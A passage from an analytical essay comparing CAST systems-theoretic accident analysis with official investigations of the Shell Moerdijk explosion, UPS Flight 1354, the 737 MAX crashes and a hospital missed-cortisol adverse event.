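In the third step the analyst works upward from the physical process, asking at each level why the controls were not effective. Leveson concludes that no physical protection failed until the vessels burst. The device on the flare line kept liquid out, as intended. The relief valves could handle the event they were designed for, a fault in the hydrogen supply. They were not designed for a runaway reaction, so more reliable valves would not have prevented the explosion. The designers had estimated that such a reaction would reach only about 74°C and a few bar, too little to open the valves.

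One detail fits this conclusion less well. The device on the flare line triggered twice that evening. The line reopened after the first time but stayed closed after the second, and the Board could not establish why. Leveson notes that engineers found no physical reason and says somebody should examine the software closely. One protection may therefore not have worked as intended, although an open flare line alone probably could not have coped with the final surge of gas.

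Shell had set up the process control computer for normal production, when it could hold a chosen heating rate by itself, but it had no automatic control for heating the unit after a catalyst change. Staff switched most controls to manual during a maintenance stop, supposedly to give the panel operator more flexibility. He then had to balance several flows that affected one another, using a single large pump with its valves almost closed, which made the flows unsteady. His screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and the reactors had too few sensors to detect a hot spot. The unit had no emergency stop button.

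### What the operators believed

The panel operator and the team leader had plenty of experience running the unit in production, but neither had ever restarted it with fresh catalyst, a procedure done only every three or four years. A site safety report from 2000 stated that only experienced operators should start up and shut down the plant.

Both men expected levels and pressures to fluctuate and alarms to sound, because this had happened in earlier heating operations. When the unit seemed to be warming too slowly, adding heat was a natural response. The alarm for high reactor temperature sounded only 23 seconds before the explosion. Leveson points out that people first try to work out what a strange signal means, so the shutdown has to be automatic if there is no time for that.

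The operators also followed their work instructions, which were wrong. The instructions omitted the required nitrogen flow and the heating rate, which Shell's design data specified as 30°C per hour. The two men agreed on 50°C per hour with a process engineer. Operators had written the instructions by revising the 2011 version, which came from the 2007 version, because they found the designers' manual too complicated to use. Over the years, people had removed details they thought inessential.

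Restoring the missing figures would not have ensured enough nitrogen, because Shell found after the accident that the design figure was itself wrong. The designers had specified 475 kilograms per hour, but the plate needed about 1,700. The flow that evening was 240. Operators who followed the original design exactly would still have supplied less than a third of the nitrogen required. An investigator who checked only whether people had complied with the design would have missed this error.

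Leveson and the Board judge the operators differently. Shell taught its operators to stabilize, slow down and stop a process when it exceeded its limits. The Board found that the operators had several reasons to do so that evening, as well as the means, and were wrong to let the process continue. Leveson finds their actions appropriate, or at least understandable, because Shell's policy allowed staff to continue outside the limits during a startup if this was not dangerous, and the operators lacked the knowledge to judge whether it was.

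The Board and Leveson hardly disagree about the facts. The Board also wrote that Shell had put the operators in a position where they could not foresee the consequences of their decisions. Leveson's account is more useful for prevention, because telling the next crew to respect alarms will do little if alarms sound throughout every normal restart. But a strict rule to stop whenever the unit exceeded a limit would not have required anyone to understand the chemistry. Shell could have had such a rule if it had been willing to interrupt startups and had set limits that a normal startup would not exceed.

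### The catalyst nobody retested

The operators' most important belief was that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Their managers, the safety engineers and the plant's designers believed it too. The belief was reasonable for the catalyst Shell used in 1977, because Shell had heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with it that year and found no reaction.

Shell later changed the catalyst. In 1999 and 2000 it compared products from three manufacturers, but the tests concentrated on normal production and did not include ethylbenzene. It chose one as a "drop-in" replacement, meaning one that required no changes to equipment or procedures. In 2011 the manufacturer altered its production process, which left considerably more hexavalent chromium in the pellets. It did not report this separately because the new pellets still met the specification agreed with Shell, but a reader could have worked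 out the increase from the product's safety information sheet. Shell's 2014 risk screening assumed that the new pellets had the same properties as the old ones.

Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at Shell, later explained the accident at a meeting reported by KIVI, the Dutch engineering society. She said that Shell had not tested for this reaction because it considered the liquid inert. Shell's experiments therefore could not correct that belief. A study of reaction hazards in 2010 and 2011 had the same weakness. The study team had literature on reactions between chromium oxide and many similar liquids, but did not ask whether ethylbenzene might react too.

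Shell had also had two warnings. In 1999 the Moerdijk unit had a runaway reaction after staff added hydrogen too quickly. Shell fitted extra temperature protection but still maintained that a runaway was impossible in these reactors. A few years before the explosion, a Shell plant of the same design at Nanhai, in China, had a runaway while heating up, and temperatures rose hundreds of degrees above what the designers had thought possible. The operators there suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak. Nanhai escaped an explosion partly because its operators opened the flare line in time and had circulated the liquid for six hours before heating, compared with about 45 minutes at Moerdijk.

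Companies try to catch such problems through management of change, a procedure for assessing the risks of a change before making it. Dutch regulations required Shell to have such a procedure, and it did. The Dutch Safety Board found that Shell had broken its own policy and that a basic test at the time of the changes could have revealed the reaction. But the procedure only works if people recognize that a change matters. The manufacturer was still within its specification, Shell thought it was buying the same product, and whoever shortened the work instructions thought the details they cut were unimportant. In her 2026 paper, Leveson suggests checking more directly, by recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and monitoring whether they still hold. A company that had written "this catalyst does not react with ethylbenzene" would have had a reason to recheck that assumption whenever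 the catalyst changed.

The shared belief that the heating phase was safe also at least partly explains why so many protections were inadequate at once. Designers chose relief valves that were too small, managers assigned inexperienced operators, and analysts left the unit out of their accident scenarios. These weaknesses had a common cause, whereas in a simple version of the Swiss cheese model the holes in different layers line up by chance. Adding another layer designed on the same assumption would therefore have done little good.

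### The regulators

Dutch inspectors supervised Shell mainly by checking its safety management system, the company's own set of procedures for controlling risk. They verified that suitable procedures existed on paper and made spot checks on their use. Shell Moerdijk's system had about 350 procedures and guidelines, and its safety report was about 1,000 pages long. Dutch law required the company to analyse ten accident scenarios for each plant, but none of the ten for this plant involved Unit 4800.

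The site had the highest hazard rating of the 72 companies under this regime in its province, but also one of the best scores for safety management. The good score reduced the inspection it needed. Leveson observes that with fewer inspection days, inspectors find it harder to judge a company's risks in depth. This created a feedback loop in which a good reputation reduced the chance of finding evidence against it. An analyst could not draw this loop in an AcciMap that followed HPOG's rule about arrows. In the five years before the explosion, inspectors looked at hazard identification and risk assessment only once, in 2011. They rated it "moderate" and did not follow up.

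The Board considered it unreasonable to expect inspectors with little time to find deep flaws that Shell itself had not foreseen, though it wanted them to ask more questions of companies with good ratings. Leveson expects more of inspectors, arguing that they did not need to understand the chemistry to notice that the work instructions departed from Shell's required format, or that the operators lacked the experience required by Shell's safety report. She recommends spending the limited inspection time on the most dangerous activities, such as restarts. Her recommendation seems right, but it is easier to make after a restart has gone wrong. An inspector in 2013 would have had to choose among many activities, and Shell had described this restart as low risk in its documents.

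### Looking at the whole structure

Examining the controllers one at a time can hide problems between them, so in the fourth step the analyst looks at the structure as a whole. Leveson considers the safety management system, the safety information system, safety culture, communication and coordination, and change over time.

Shell's handling of safety information was the clearest weakness. Designers knew the limits for starting up the unit but put them in a manual that its users could not follow. The lessons from Nanhai, including a recommendation to reassess the single central pump, apparently led to no change at Moerdijk. Leveson cites a 1982 study of six companies in which the quality of the safety information system was the second most important difference between firms with high and low accident rates, after top managers' concern for safety. Six firms are too few to prove much, but information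 that existed somewhere in Shell could clearly have prevented this accident.

Coordination also looks poor. Sometimes the computer controlled certain temperatures and sometimes the panel operator did, and Leveson asks whether the operator always knew when he had control. The two injured contractors came from different companies, and it is unclear whether anyone had told their managers about the restart.

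Leveson's argument about culture is weaker. She thinks that Shell Moerdijk had a "compliance culture", in which people mostly tried to satisfy standards and regulators. Her evidence includes the site's only safety culture survey in four years, which covered 28 of its more than 800 employees. Such a small survey is a good reason to doubt Shell's high opinion of its own culture, but it does not show what the culture was like. Most of her other evidence comes from the events she is trying to explain. If the evidence for a weak culture is that the warning from Nanhai was ignored, then the weak culture does little to explain why it was ignored.

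### Decisions without recorded reasons

CAST requires the analyst to explain why people acted as they did, but the Board's report often does not contain the answer. In those cases, Leveson writes the question that investigators should have asked. The first two columns of the table below condense some of her examples, and the last column shows why the answer matters.

| What happened | Unanswered question | What depends on the answer |
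|---|---|---|
| Managers assigned operators who had never done this kind of restart | Was nobody more experienced available, or did the managers not know the rule? | Whether to train more people or to enforce the rule better |
| Shell set up the control computer for normal production only | Was automatic control of startup impractical or too expensive, or did safety have a low priority? | Whether to reprogram the computer or change the startup itself |
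| The unit had no emergency stop button | Was the reason cost, complacency or engineering? | Whether adding a button would be a good idea |
| Nobody reopened the flare line the second time | Was there an audible alarm, and what else were the operators doing? | Whether to change the alarms or the workload |
| Shell's design engineers approved deficient work instructions | Did they know that operators had written them? | Whether to improve the review or change who writes the instructions |
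| Moerdijk did not act on the runaway at Nanhai | Did its safety managers know about it? | Whether to improve communication or the assessment of warnings |

The questions are probably the most valuable part of Leveson's analysis. An analyst who sees only that inexperienced operators ran the restart will recommend more training. That would waste money if experienced operators were at home that evening and the manager who drew up the rota had never heard of the rule. Leveson leaves the question open to avoid recommending a remedy for a cause she has only guessed.

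This discipline is hard to keep. In her original analysis, Leveson reported that the Board did not know why the flare line had not reset the second time. In her 2026 summary, she lists the missing reset among several features that somebody decided to leave out. She also treats managers more harshly than operators. She reconstructs the operators' beliefs in detail, but describes plant safety management as "largely ineffectual" and says that much of its work went into minimal compliance. One likely reason is that the Board's report contains far more about the operators' evening than about the managers' decisions over the previous fifteen years, and almost nothing about safety management at Shell's headquarters.

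The Board's investigators may have asked about the gaps and received no useful answer, or left the answer out of a report that was already 210 pages long. Some decisions dated from the 1990s, and the people who made them may have forgotten their reasons. Leveson believes that investigators using CAST from the start would have filled many of the gaps. This is plausible, but an analysis done afterwards from documents cannot show it.

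### The improvement program

In the last step, the analyst turns the findings into recommendations for every part of the control structure. Leveson recommends that Shell redesign the control computer to help operators in all hazardous non-routine work, have knowledgeable people review work instructions, and make someone responsible for ensuring that operators have the right experience. She also wants the company to find better warning signs than leaks and to change its contracts so that suppliers report potentially critical changes. She leaves it to chemical engineers to fix the reactor design.

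Many of her other recommendations are so vague that a plant manager could agree to all of them and change very little. She tells Shell to evaluate and improve its safety information system, study its safety culture, and find out why its audits missed so much. These recommendations follow from the unanswered questions, since it is difficult to specify a repair without knowing what went wrong.

IChemE, the professional institution for chemical engineers, drew four lessons from the accident that are easier to act on: basing safeguards on measured reaction data, reviewing every change to the plant or its procedures beforehand, marking the critical steps and limits in procedures, and designing control systems that remain stable during startup. Den Hollander's lesson was to let outsiders help review a design team's program of experiments. This directly addresses the problem that people at Shell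 did not test what they already believed.

The Board's report suggests that investigators did not need CAST to find the organizational causes. The Board identified four underlying causes: Shell had not controlled the risks of changes, had lost information between design and operation, had not stopped the process when it should have, and had not learned enough from Nanhai. It recommended that Shell re-examine old assumptions, including risks it had previously ruled out, and make sure lessons reached the people responsible for safety. Leveson calls the report much better than most and says that her recommendations are similar, though more extensive and detailed. She mainly adds the unanswered questions, attention to Shell's headquarters and the catalyst manufacturer, and a fuller explanation of why the operators carried on.

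Neither account shows whether the recommendations work. KIVI reported that Shell changed its startup procedures after the explosion. But in November 2015, four months after the Board published its report, ethylene oxide began to leak at the same site. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Emission of ethylene oxide at Shell Moerdijk*, more than 27 tonnes of this very hazardous gas escaped over two months before anyone noticed. In June 2019 a court fined Shell €2.5 million for the explosion and the emissions together, according to Meijer's *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine* (2019). The court found that the company had broken the Working Conditions Act and the Environmental Management Act, NL Times reported in *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019).

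The leak was another failure of feedback at a site that had just received a thorough report on its weaknesses. An improvement program therefore needs someone to check whether the changes have worked, using better evidence than a record of completed actions. The Board had found that Shell Moerdijk dealt promptly with the actions in its tracking system before the explosion, too. The leak does not test CAST, because Leveson did her analysis after the leak.

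## CAST and official investigations in aviation

Civil aviation has long had professional accident investigators, so a CAST analysis has to improve on stronger existing investigations there than in most industries. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents. It ends an investigation with findings, a statement of probable cause, and recommendations to whoever it thinks should act.

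### What the NTSB found at Birmingham

At about 4:47 a.m. on 14 August 2013, UPS Flight 1354, an Airbus A300 carrying cargo from Louisville, flew into trees less than a mile short of a runway at Birmingham, Alabama. Both pilots died. The NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014) describes how the approach went wrong.

The airport had closed its longest runway until 5:00. That runway had a precision approach, in which equipment on the ground guides an aircraft down the correct slope. The pilots had to use a shorter runway without such guidance, and planned to follow a slope calculated by their flight management computer. But neither pilot noticed that the computer still held an instruction from earlier in the flight to go directly to the airport, which made the calculated slope meaningless. When the autopilot did not start down the slope, the captain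 switched, without telling the first officer, to a mode that descends at whatever rate the pilot sets. He then increased the rate to 1,500 feet per minute.

UPS required its pilots to abandon a landing if they were still descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet, but this crew continued. The first officer did not call out the minimum altitude, and the captain flew through it without having seen the runway. A warning about the rate of descent sounded at about 250 feet above the ground. The pilots saw the runway a few seconds later, just before the aircraft hit the trees.

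The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew continued an unstable approach and failed to monitor their altitude. It listed six contributing factors: the computer setup, the captain's silence about the change of mode, the crew's expectation that they would come out of the cloud at 1,000 feet, the missing callouts, the captain's poor performance, and the first officer's fatigue. Only the expectation about the cloud clearly involves something outside the cockpit, because the NTSB attributed it to incomplete weather information. In *Safety board finds multiple errors in UPS crash*, Lowy (2014) reported for the Associated Press that pilot errors had caused the accident, which is a fair reading of the NTSB's statement.

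The NTSB's twenty recommendations look quite different. Fifteen went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, two to UPS, two to the pilots' union and one to Airbus. The NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines turn on automatic altitude callouts, which UPS had not turned on in its A300s. It asked Airbus for a conspicuous signal when pilots have programmed an approach incorrectly. It also traced the missing weather information as thoroughly as any CAST analyst could have. UPS's software automatically deleted the remarks section of weather reports, which gave the variable cloud height, and air traffic controllers left the same remarks out of their recorded broadcast. Three recommendations address those omissions.

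The NTSB named the crew as the cause but asked almost every other party involved to make changes. Comparing CAST only with the probable cause statement would therefore overstate CAST's advantages.

### What CAST asks about the same crash

In *Increasing Learning from Accidents*, a 2019 MIT technical report, Malmquist, Leveson and three colleagues used the Birmingham crash to argue for a systems approach. As an illustration, the table below applies CAST's standard questions about controllers to the NTSB's findings. It does not reproduce the MIT report's analysis. The last column gives the NTSB's nearest recommendation.

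| Controller | NTSB's finding | Question CAST adds | NTSB's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | He had flown this kind of approach poorly in training | How did UPS decide that he was ready to fly it at night? | None on following up poor training results |
| First officer | She was tired and did not report it | What did she expect to happen if she did? | Review the fatigue reporting system |
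| Dispatcher | He or she knew about the runway closure and low cloud but did not discuss them with the pilots | Did dispatchers have the time, and did they think pilots already knew? | Train dispatchers and pilots together |
| UPS managers | They had not activated the altitude callouts | Who decided this, and what did they think the callouts were for? | Require airlines to activate them |
| FAA | It had not required airlines to use steady descents | Why not, when the NTSB had asked for this? | Prohibit the older technique |
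| Airport | It closed the precision runway until 5:00 | Did anyone check the closure against scheduled arrivals? | None |

The first officer's case shows what such a question can add. UPS policy allowed a tired pilot to come off duty immediately, and the NTSB treated her not doing so as her own failure. Yet in its recommendations, it asked for an independent review of whether the reporting system was nonpunitive in practice, and mentioned pilots who lose sick leave after reporting fatigue. A pilot who expected to lose leave had a reason to fly tired. Investigators can no longer ask her whether this influenced her, but they could ask her colleagues how they made the same decision.

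UPS and the union had the best information, but both also had positions to defend. UPS argued that fatigue should not count as a factor, while the union wanted stricter rules on duty hours. According to Flying magazine, the NTSB removed both from the investigation after they argued in public about the cause. The NTSB found that the crew's schedule would have complied with the stricter rules. Asking about reporting was therefore more useful than arguing further about hours, and the NTSB's recommendations had already shifted toward reporting.

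CAST has a clearer advantage in analysing the regulator's role. In 2006 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require airlines to use a steady descent instead of the older "dive and drive" technique, in which pilots descend quickly to the minimum altitude and level off there until they see the runway. The FAA published advice on steady descents but did not require them. The NTSB rated this alternative response as acceptable until the Birmingham investigation, when it changed the rating to unacceptable.

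An analyst drawing the control structure would have to include the NTSB here, because its recommendations and ratings help control aviation risk in the United States. The analyst would ask what the NTSB believed about airline practice when it accepted the FAA's response. The NTSB is badly placed to ask this about itself, so a reanalysis by outsiders has some value even when the official investigators are good.

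The NTSB's twenty recommendations also do not follow up two of its findings: the captain's errors matched weaknesses that instructors had already seen, and pilots in general would benefit from more practice at nonprecision approaches. This may be because an airline can switch on an altitude callout fairly easily, while it is much harder to decide what to do about a pilot who passes his checks but repeatedly struggles with one manoeuvre. For the same reason, CAST's extra questions do not automatically produce better recommendations. The NTSB's request to activate the callouts is specific, and an inspector can check whether an airline has complied. An inquiry into why managers left them off might find no one who remembers the reason, or it might reveal a wider problem in how UPS assessed optional safety equipment.

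### The 737 MAX and the standards behind it

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail. Investigators had already published several long reports when Rose (2024), an MIT student, reanalysed the crashes with CAST in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*. Rose noted that most existing analyses identified Boeing's wrong assumptions about pilots but did not systematically question the assessment methods that had let those assumptions through.

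Aircraft makers commonly follow two documents from the engineering body SAE, ARP4754 and ARP4761. According to Rose's thesis, which Leveson supervised, most of the techniques in these documents date from the mid-twentieth century, and SAE formalized them in the 1990s.

Engineers following this process judge the effects of each possible failure and rate its severity, and the rating guides design decisions. The rating depends partly on what the engineers expect the crew to do, and the standards assume that crews follow documented procedures. If pilots can be relied on to deal with a failure, it gets a milder rating and the design needs less protection. MCAS relied on one sensor, and the design met every certification requirement. The official Lion Air report, which Rose quotes, found that relying on one sensor had seemed appropriate because of wrong assumptions about the crew and an incomplete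 review of the other effects in the cockpit.

Boeing had documented its assumption that if the stabilizer moved continuously and pushed the nose down, pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the checklist for one. Rose found that this rested on an undocumented assumption that a false MCAS activation would always look continuous. But MCAS moved the stabilizer by no more than 2.5 degrees, pilots could counter the movement with their electric trim switches, and MCAS then paused for five seconds before it could act again. The pilots therefore saw something that did not match the checklist's description.

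The standards tell engineers to record assumptions so that someone can confirm or correct them, but Rose points out that engineers list the ones they already have some doubt about. Leveson's suggestion to record and monitor assumptions would therefore have helped less here than at Shell, because this assumption was implicit in one Boeing had already written down.

Another limitation concerns fault trees, diagrams that work down from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails, but Rose argues that they cannot get meaningful probabilities for unsafe interactions between functions that are all working as intended. One tree in his slides covers a runaway stabilizer that begins with a false MCAS signal, and includes a probability below one in a billion. A separate tree traces a bad sensor to misleading airspeed and altitude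 readings. In the accidents, one bad sensor caused both problems, and the crews had to handle them at the same time.

The process also handles loops and repeated actions poorly. Under the guidance, engineers who combine a failure with an unusual flight condition are supposed to make sure that the two are independent. Rose asks whether a false MCAS activation is independent of the aircraft leaving its normal range of flight. It presumably isn't, since repeated nose-down movements can take the aircraft out of that range. An engineer who multiplied the two probabilities as if they were independent would badly underestimate the risk.

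The standards already contain relevant checks. ARP4754 requires engineers to ask whether a requirement contains factual errors, and ARP4761 includes an analysis of how software errors or pilot training could undermine a fault tree. Rose argues that these checks give no step-by-step way to challenge what engineers believe about a system. He seems right about the hidden assumption. The case is weaker for the effects in the cockpit, because the Lion Air report called Boeing's review of them incomplete, and a company can do an incomplete review under any standard.

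Rose then applied STPA to the same systems and found that it could help with all four limitations: human behaviour, hidden assumptions, accidents without failures, and circular causes. This is only weak evidence that STPA would have prevented the crashes, because he already knew which interaction to look for.

### How far aviation has adopted the methods

Researchers seem to use these methods much more than official investigators do. The review *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists AcciMap and STAMP with CAST among four systems methods widely used in the safety literature. Published CAST work in aviation includes studies of Air France Flight 447 and a fifty-page chapter on Delta Air Lines Flight 191, *Causal Analysis Based on Systems Theory (CAST) in Complex Systems* (2024). Some analysts come from the industry, such as Paul Nelson, who was a pilot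 at Comair and whose analysis of the airline's 2006 crash at Lexington, Kentucky, is used in course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare.

Regulators have shown more interest in STPA. In 2024 the FAA published an evaluation in which experts from its own staff, the European and Brazilian regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and NASA learned STPA, applied it to real systems and assessed its benefits and limitations. The FAA wrote it with John Thomas of MIT, who also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. The evaluation did not commit regulators to using STPA, and it was about predicting hazards rather than investigating accidents.

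South Africa's accident investigators follow ICAO's international guidance, and by 2023 they had received no training in systems-theoretic methods. They agreed to let a master's student apply two of these methods, AcciMap and CAST, to the crash of a Cessna 441 that flew into the Tygerberg mountain near Cape Town in August 2015 with five people on board. The analysis appears in *Applying Human Factors and Ergonomics System Analysis Methods* (Fischer, 2023).

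The accident resembled the one at Birmingham. It happened at about 4:29 a.m., after the crew had flown through the night. An air traffic radar had failed and the pilots were flying a nonprecision approach. The co-pilot had previously flown that type of aircraft for only 1.2 hours. The official investigators made one recommendation, that the operator, WestAir, set up a safety management system covering fatigue, human performance and change. Fischer's AcciMap led to 14 recommendations and her CAST analysis to 15.

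These totals exaggerate the difference. Two of the fifteen CAST recommendations are for regulators to keep radar equipment up to date, two concern terrain warning systems in small aircraft, and two are for more resources for safety and training. WestAir could also carry out several of the others by properly implementing the one official recommendation, but it could not maintain the radar or change the rule that exempted such a light aircraft from carrying a terrain warning system. Fischer says the official investigators had identified similar contributory factors. They lacked a step that required them to write a recommendation for each organization involved, which both systems methods provided.

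American investigators have reached strongly systemic conclusions in their own reports. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that some helicopter operators wrongly believed that the published route altitudes separated them from airplanes. Airplane pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes that crossed their approach paths. In CAST's terms, both groups had faulty process models, which the published information did not correct.

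Feedback to the regulator was no better. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the FAA already held reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). "The data was in their own systems," she told reporters. This contrasts sharply with the 2014 statement about Birmingham. Advocates of CAST who want to show that it adds something will have to compare it with official reports like this one.

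The investigation of another UPS crash, Flight 2976 in November 2025, has shown a similar pattern. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* reports from an NTSB hearing that Boeing wrongly analysed an incident in 2002, and that this analysis hid the significance of nine later ones. Shell made much the same mistake with the runaway at Nanhai.

### The advantage of going second

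Every reanalysis described so far began after somebody else had collected the evidence, and its author already knew the outcome. Dekker writes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that one of the safest bets an investigator can make is that he or she knows more about an accident than the people caught up in it. A critic can reasonably suspect that any intelligent person who spends months on a finished report will find more in it, with or without CAST.

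CAST's developers partly answer the concern about hindsight by saying that the method directs it away from blame. Their teaching slides warn about hindsight bias, and a 2024 MIT analysis of a hospital laboratory event describes the aim as finding out why unsafe actions "appeared reasonable at the time". At Birmingham, the captain believed that the aircraft was too high, and it had begun the final descent 200 feet above the published minimum for that point. Descending quickly therefore made sense to him, an explanation that relies only on what he could have known.

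The answer works for judging people but not for choosing causes. An analyst notices the deactivated callouts and the closed runway because an aircraft crashed. UPS had presumably flown its A300s with the callouts off on many nights without incident, and nobody counts how often airports close a runway without consequences. Without those numbers, it is hard to estimate how much each condition raised the risk. The NTSB faces the same problem, so this is a reason to doubt accident analysis in general more than CAST in particular.

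A more specific problem is that these analyses come after the official investigation. Fischer's results suggest that this matters, since two rather different methods produced almost the same number of recommendations from the same report, and many of them overlap. Perhaps both methods are good at finding the same systemic factors, or perhaps most of the gain came from rereading the report with the intention of recommending something to everyone. One person did both analyses, so the second could easily have borrowed from the first, and nobody reread the report without a systems method for comparison.

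Analysts who rely on someone else's report are also tempted to fill its gaps. Fischer interviewed nobody, had little experience of aviation, and relied on a co-supervisor who knew the field. In her discussion of the AcciMap, she writes that the Namibian regulator *may* not have told WestAir about the dangers of flying into terrain, but in her table of recommendations she states this as fact and lists it as an event needing a remedy. She also writes that WestAir and two regulators had a reactive safety culture, though she admits there is little evidence for this. She could have avoided these problems by writing the gaps down as questions, as Leveson mostly did for Moerdijk.

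Analysts can reduce the advantage of working after an official investigation by starting without a finished accident report. In 2025, Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas applied CAST to an invented accident, based on a real incident, involving the Sikorsky S-92A. This helicopter lacks the certification for landing on raised offshore platforms but operates mostly offshore under FAA exemptions. The analysis traced unsafe decisions by crews, operators, the manufacturer and the FAA. The researchers had no official conclusions to improve on and no deaths to explain, but they already knew that the helicopter's certification did not match its work, and they wrote the accident scenario themselves.

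A typical exercise, an assignment on MIT OpenCourseWare, has students choose an official accident report, redo the analysis with CAST and compare the results. One suggested case is a collision in Brazil on which Brazilian investigators and the NTSB reached different conclusions, so even the official baseline depends on who wrote it. The exercise probably teaches CAST well, but it still gives CAST the advantage of going second in every comparison. To find out how much of the improvement comes from the method, researchers would need to give separate teams the same raw evidence and the same amount of time, and have only some of them use CAST.

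## CAST and root cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from heavy industry in the mid-1990s. Most health systems now require it after a serious adverse event, according to *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*. An adverse event is one in which care itself harms a patient. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has completed more than 1,800 analyses in one year, so medicine has far more experience with the older method than with CAST.

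### What root cause analysis has achieved

Researchers have mostly judged these analyses by the strength of their recommendations. Strong recommendations change equipment or surroundings so that harm is difficult to cause even when someone is tired or distracted, while weak ones, such as reminders, training sessions or new policies, work only if people remember them and have time to follow them.

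By this standard, hospital investigations have a poor record. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospitals' own investigations, found that recommendations were generally weak and aimed at improving the skills and knowledge of staff instead of the systems they worked in. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, graded two years of reports from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong and found few strong recommendations. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of English practice. It reports that 22 root cause analyses at a large university hospital trust produced an average of 3.5 actions each, and that 30 percent of the actions addressed the system. The trust's investigators spent much of their discussion establishing exactly what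 had gone wrong and less of it asking why.

Root cause analysis does not have to end in blame, though. Louch and colleagues include a study of 133 radiation incidents in CT scanning, in which most investigations took a "system approach". The meeting minutes contained no mention of disciplinary action, although the usual remedy was still support and further training for staff.

A grade for strength is also only a prediction based on the type of recommendation. It doesn't show whether anyone carried out the recommendation or whether it worked. In a survey of 267 staff at five English hospitals, 28 percent of those who had reported an incident received feedback, 33 percent thought the main problem had been resolved, and 60 percent had noticed similar incidents since. These answers cover all kinds of incident reports, many of which would never have led to a full analysis, but they suggest that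 problems often arise after the investigation.

Very little research connects root cause analysis to the amount of harm patients suffer. A 2013 paper by Percarpio and Watts, listed on the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis* page, related use of the method to patient safety at 139 VA medical centers. A comparison at one point in time cannot show whether the analyses made a hospital safer. Attentive managers may order more analyses and also make wards safer in other ways, while a hospital with more accidents has more to analyse.

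Trends are also hard to interpret. According to *VA hospitals performed fewer root cause analyses*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the VA's hospitals completed 1,862 root cause analyses in fiscal year 2010 and 1,523 in 2014, a fall of 18 percent, while reports of adverse events rose by 7 percent. Less analysis may have led to more harm, or staff may have become more willing to report it. VA officials did not know why the number of analyses had fallen, but suggested that hospitals might be using other methods. The government's auditors at the GAO told the department to find out why, and the department then surveyed its hospitals.

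Weak recommendations from root cause analysis are well documented, but their effect on patients is almost unknown. The "Black Box" review found no agreed way to judge whether a recommendation works, so a study would have to choose a measure before it could show that CAST does better.

### Two CAST studies

In *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events*, Leveson, Samost, Dekker and two colleagues made an early case for CAST in medicine. They applied it to 30 adverse events in cardiovascular surgery at a large medical center and compared the lessons with those a typical root cause analysis would yield. They found that individuals' unsafe actions resulted from the design of the system they worked in, not from negligence or incompetence, and recommended changing the conditions in which clinicians make decisions.

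Analyzing 30 events together has an advantage over most of the analyses described so far. A single accident can suggest that a weakness such as poor communication is systemic, but finding the same weakness behind many events is much stronger evidence.

The second study allows a closer comparison because the hospital had already done its own root cause analysis of the same event. In *Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) of an Adverse Event*, Harrington, Thomas and colleagues (2024) examined a missed blood test at a respected American academic medical center. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid for the work.

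The patient had breast cancer, had just finished chemotherapy and immunotherapy, and was about to have surgery. Immunotherapy can leave the adrenal glands unable to make enough cortisol, a hormone the body needs to withstand an operation. At an afternoon appointment to check that the patient was fit for surgery, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant ordered tests that included cortisol. The cortisol result was 0.5 micrograms per decilitre, and the normal afternoon range is 3 to 12.

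The presurgical clinician did not notice the abnormal cortisol result. The patient was short of breath with a heart rate of 122, so the clinician suspected a blood clot in the lung and sent the patient to the hospital's urgent care center. Staff there had the test results but also missed the cortisol result. A CT scan found no central clot, and an ultrasound of the heart the next day was normal. The surgeon and the oncologist both received notice of the results and symptoms, but neither identified the problem. Ten days after the test, a cardiologist from outside the hospital identified it from the same results. The patient recovered and had the operation about two weeks later.

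The hospital's investigators concluded that the presurgical clinician had read the results too quickly. They also found that the software did not flag abnormal cortisol, and that the laboratory had not phoned because cortisol was not on its list of tests with critical values. They decided that no doctor had been substantially involved. The hospital reminded presurgical staff to read results carefully and changed the software to flag some cortisol results, but kept its policy on phone calls. Its quality assurance group for doctors declined to investigate.

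Even CAST's developers call this root cause analysis above average for healthcare, because it at least recommended a change to the technology (Thomas, Harrington and Leveson, 2026, *Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event*).

### Why five clinicians missed the result

The MIT team interviewed 22 people, including clinicians, managers, laboratory leaders, software specialists and regulators. The reanalyses of Moerdijk and Birmingham, by contrast, used evidence that others had collected.

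The analysis starts with the results screen. Most abnormal results appeared in red and normal ones in black. Cortisol always appeared in black because the laboratory had left blank the field that sets which values the software flags. The normal range is 5 to 25 in the morning and 3 to 12 later in the day. The software could not easily hold two ranges for one test, so the laboratory had put both in a text note. On the screen that clinicians normally used, an asterisk marked the hidden note, but most of them did not know what the asterisk meant. The screens also did not clearly show when the blood had been drawn, which clinicians need to know to choose the right range.

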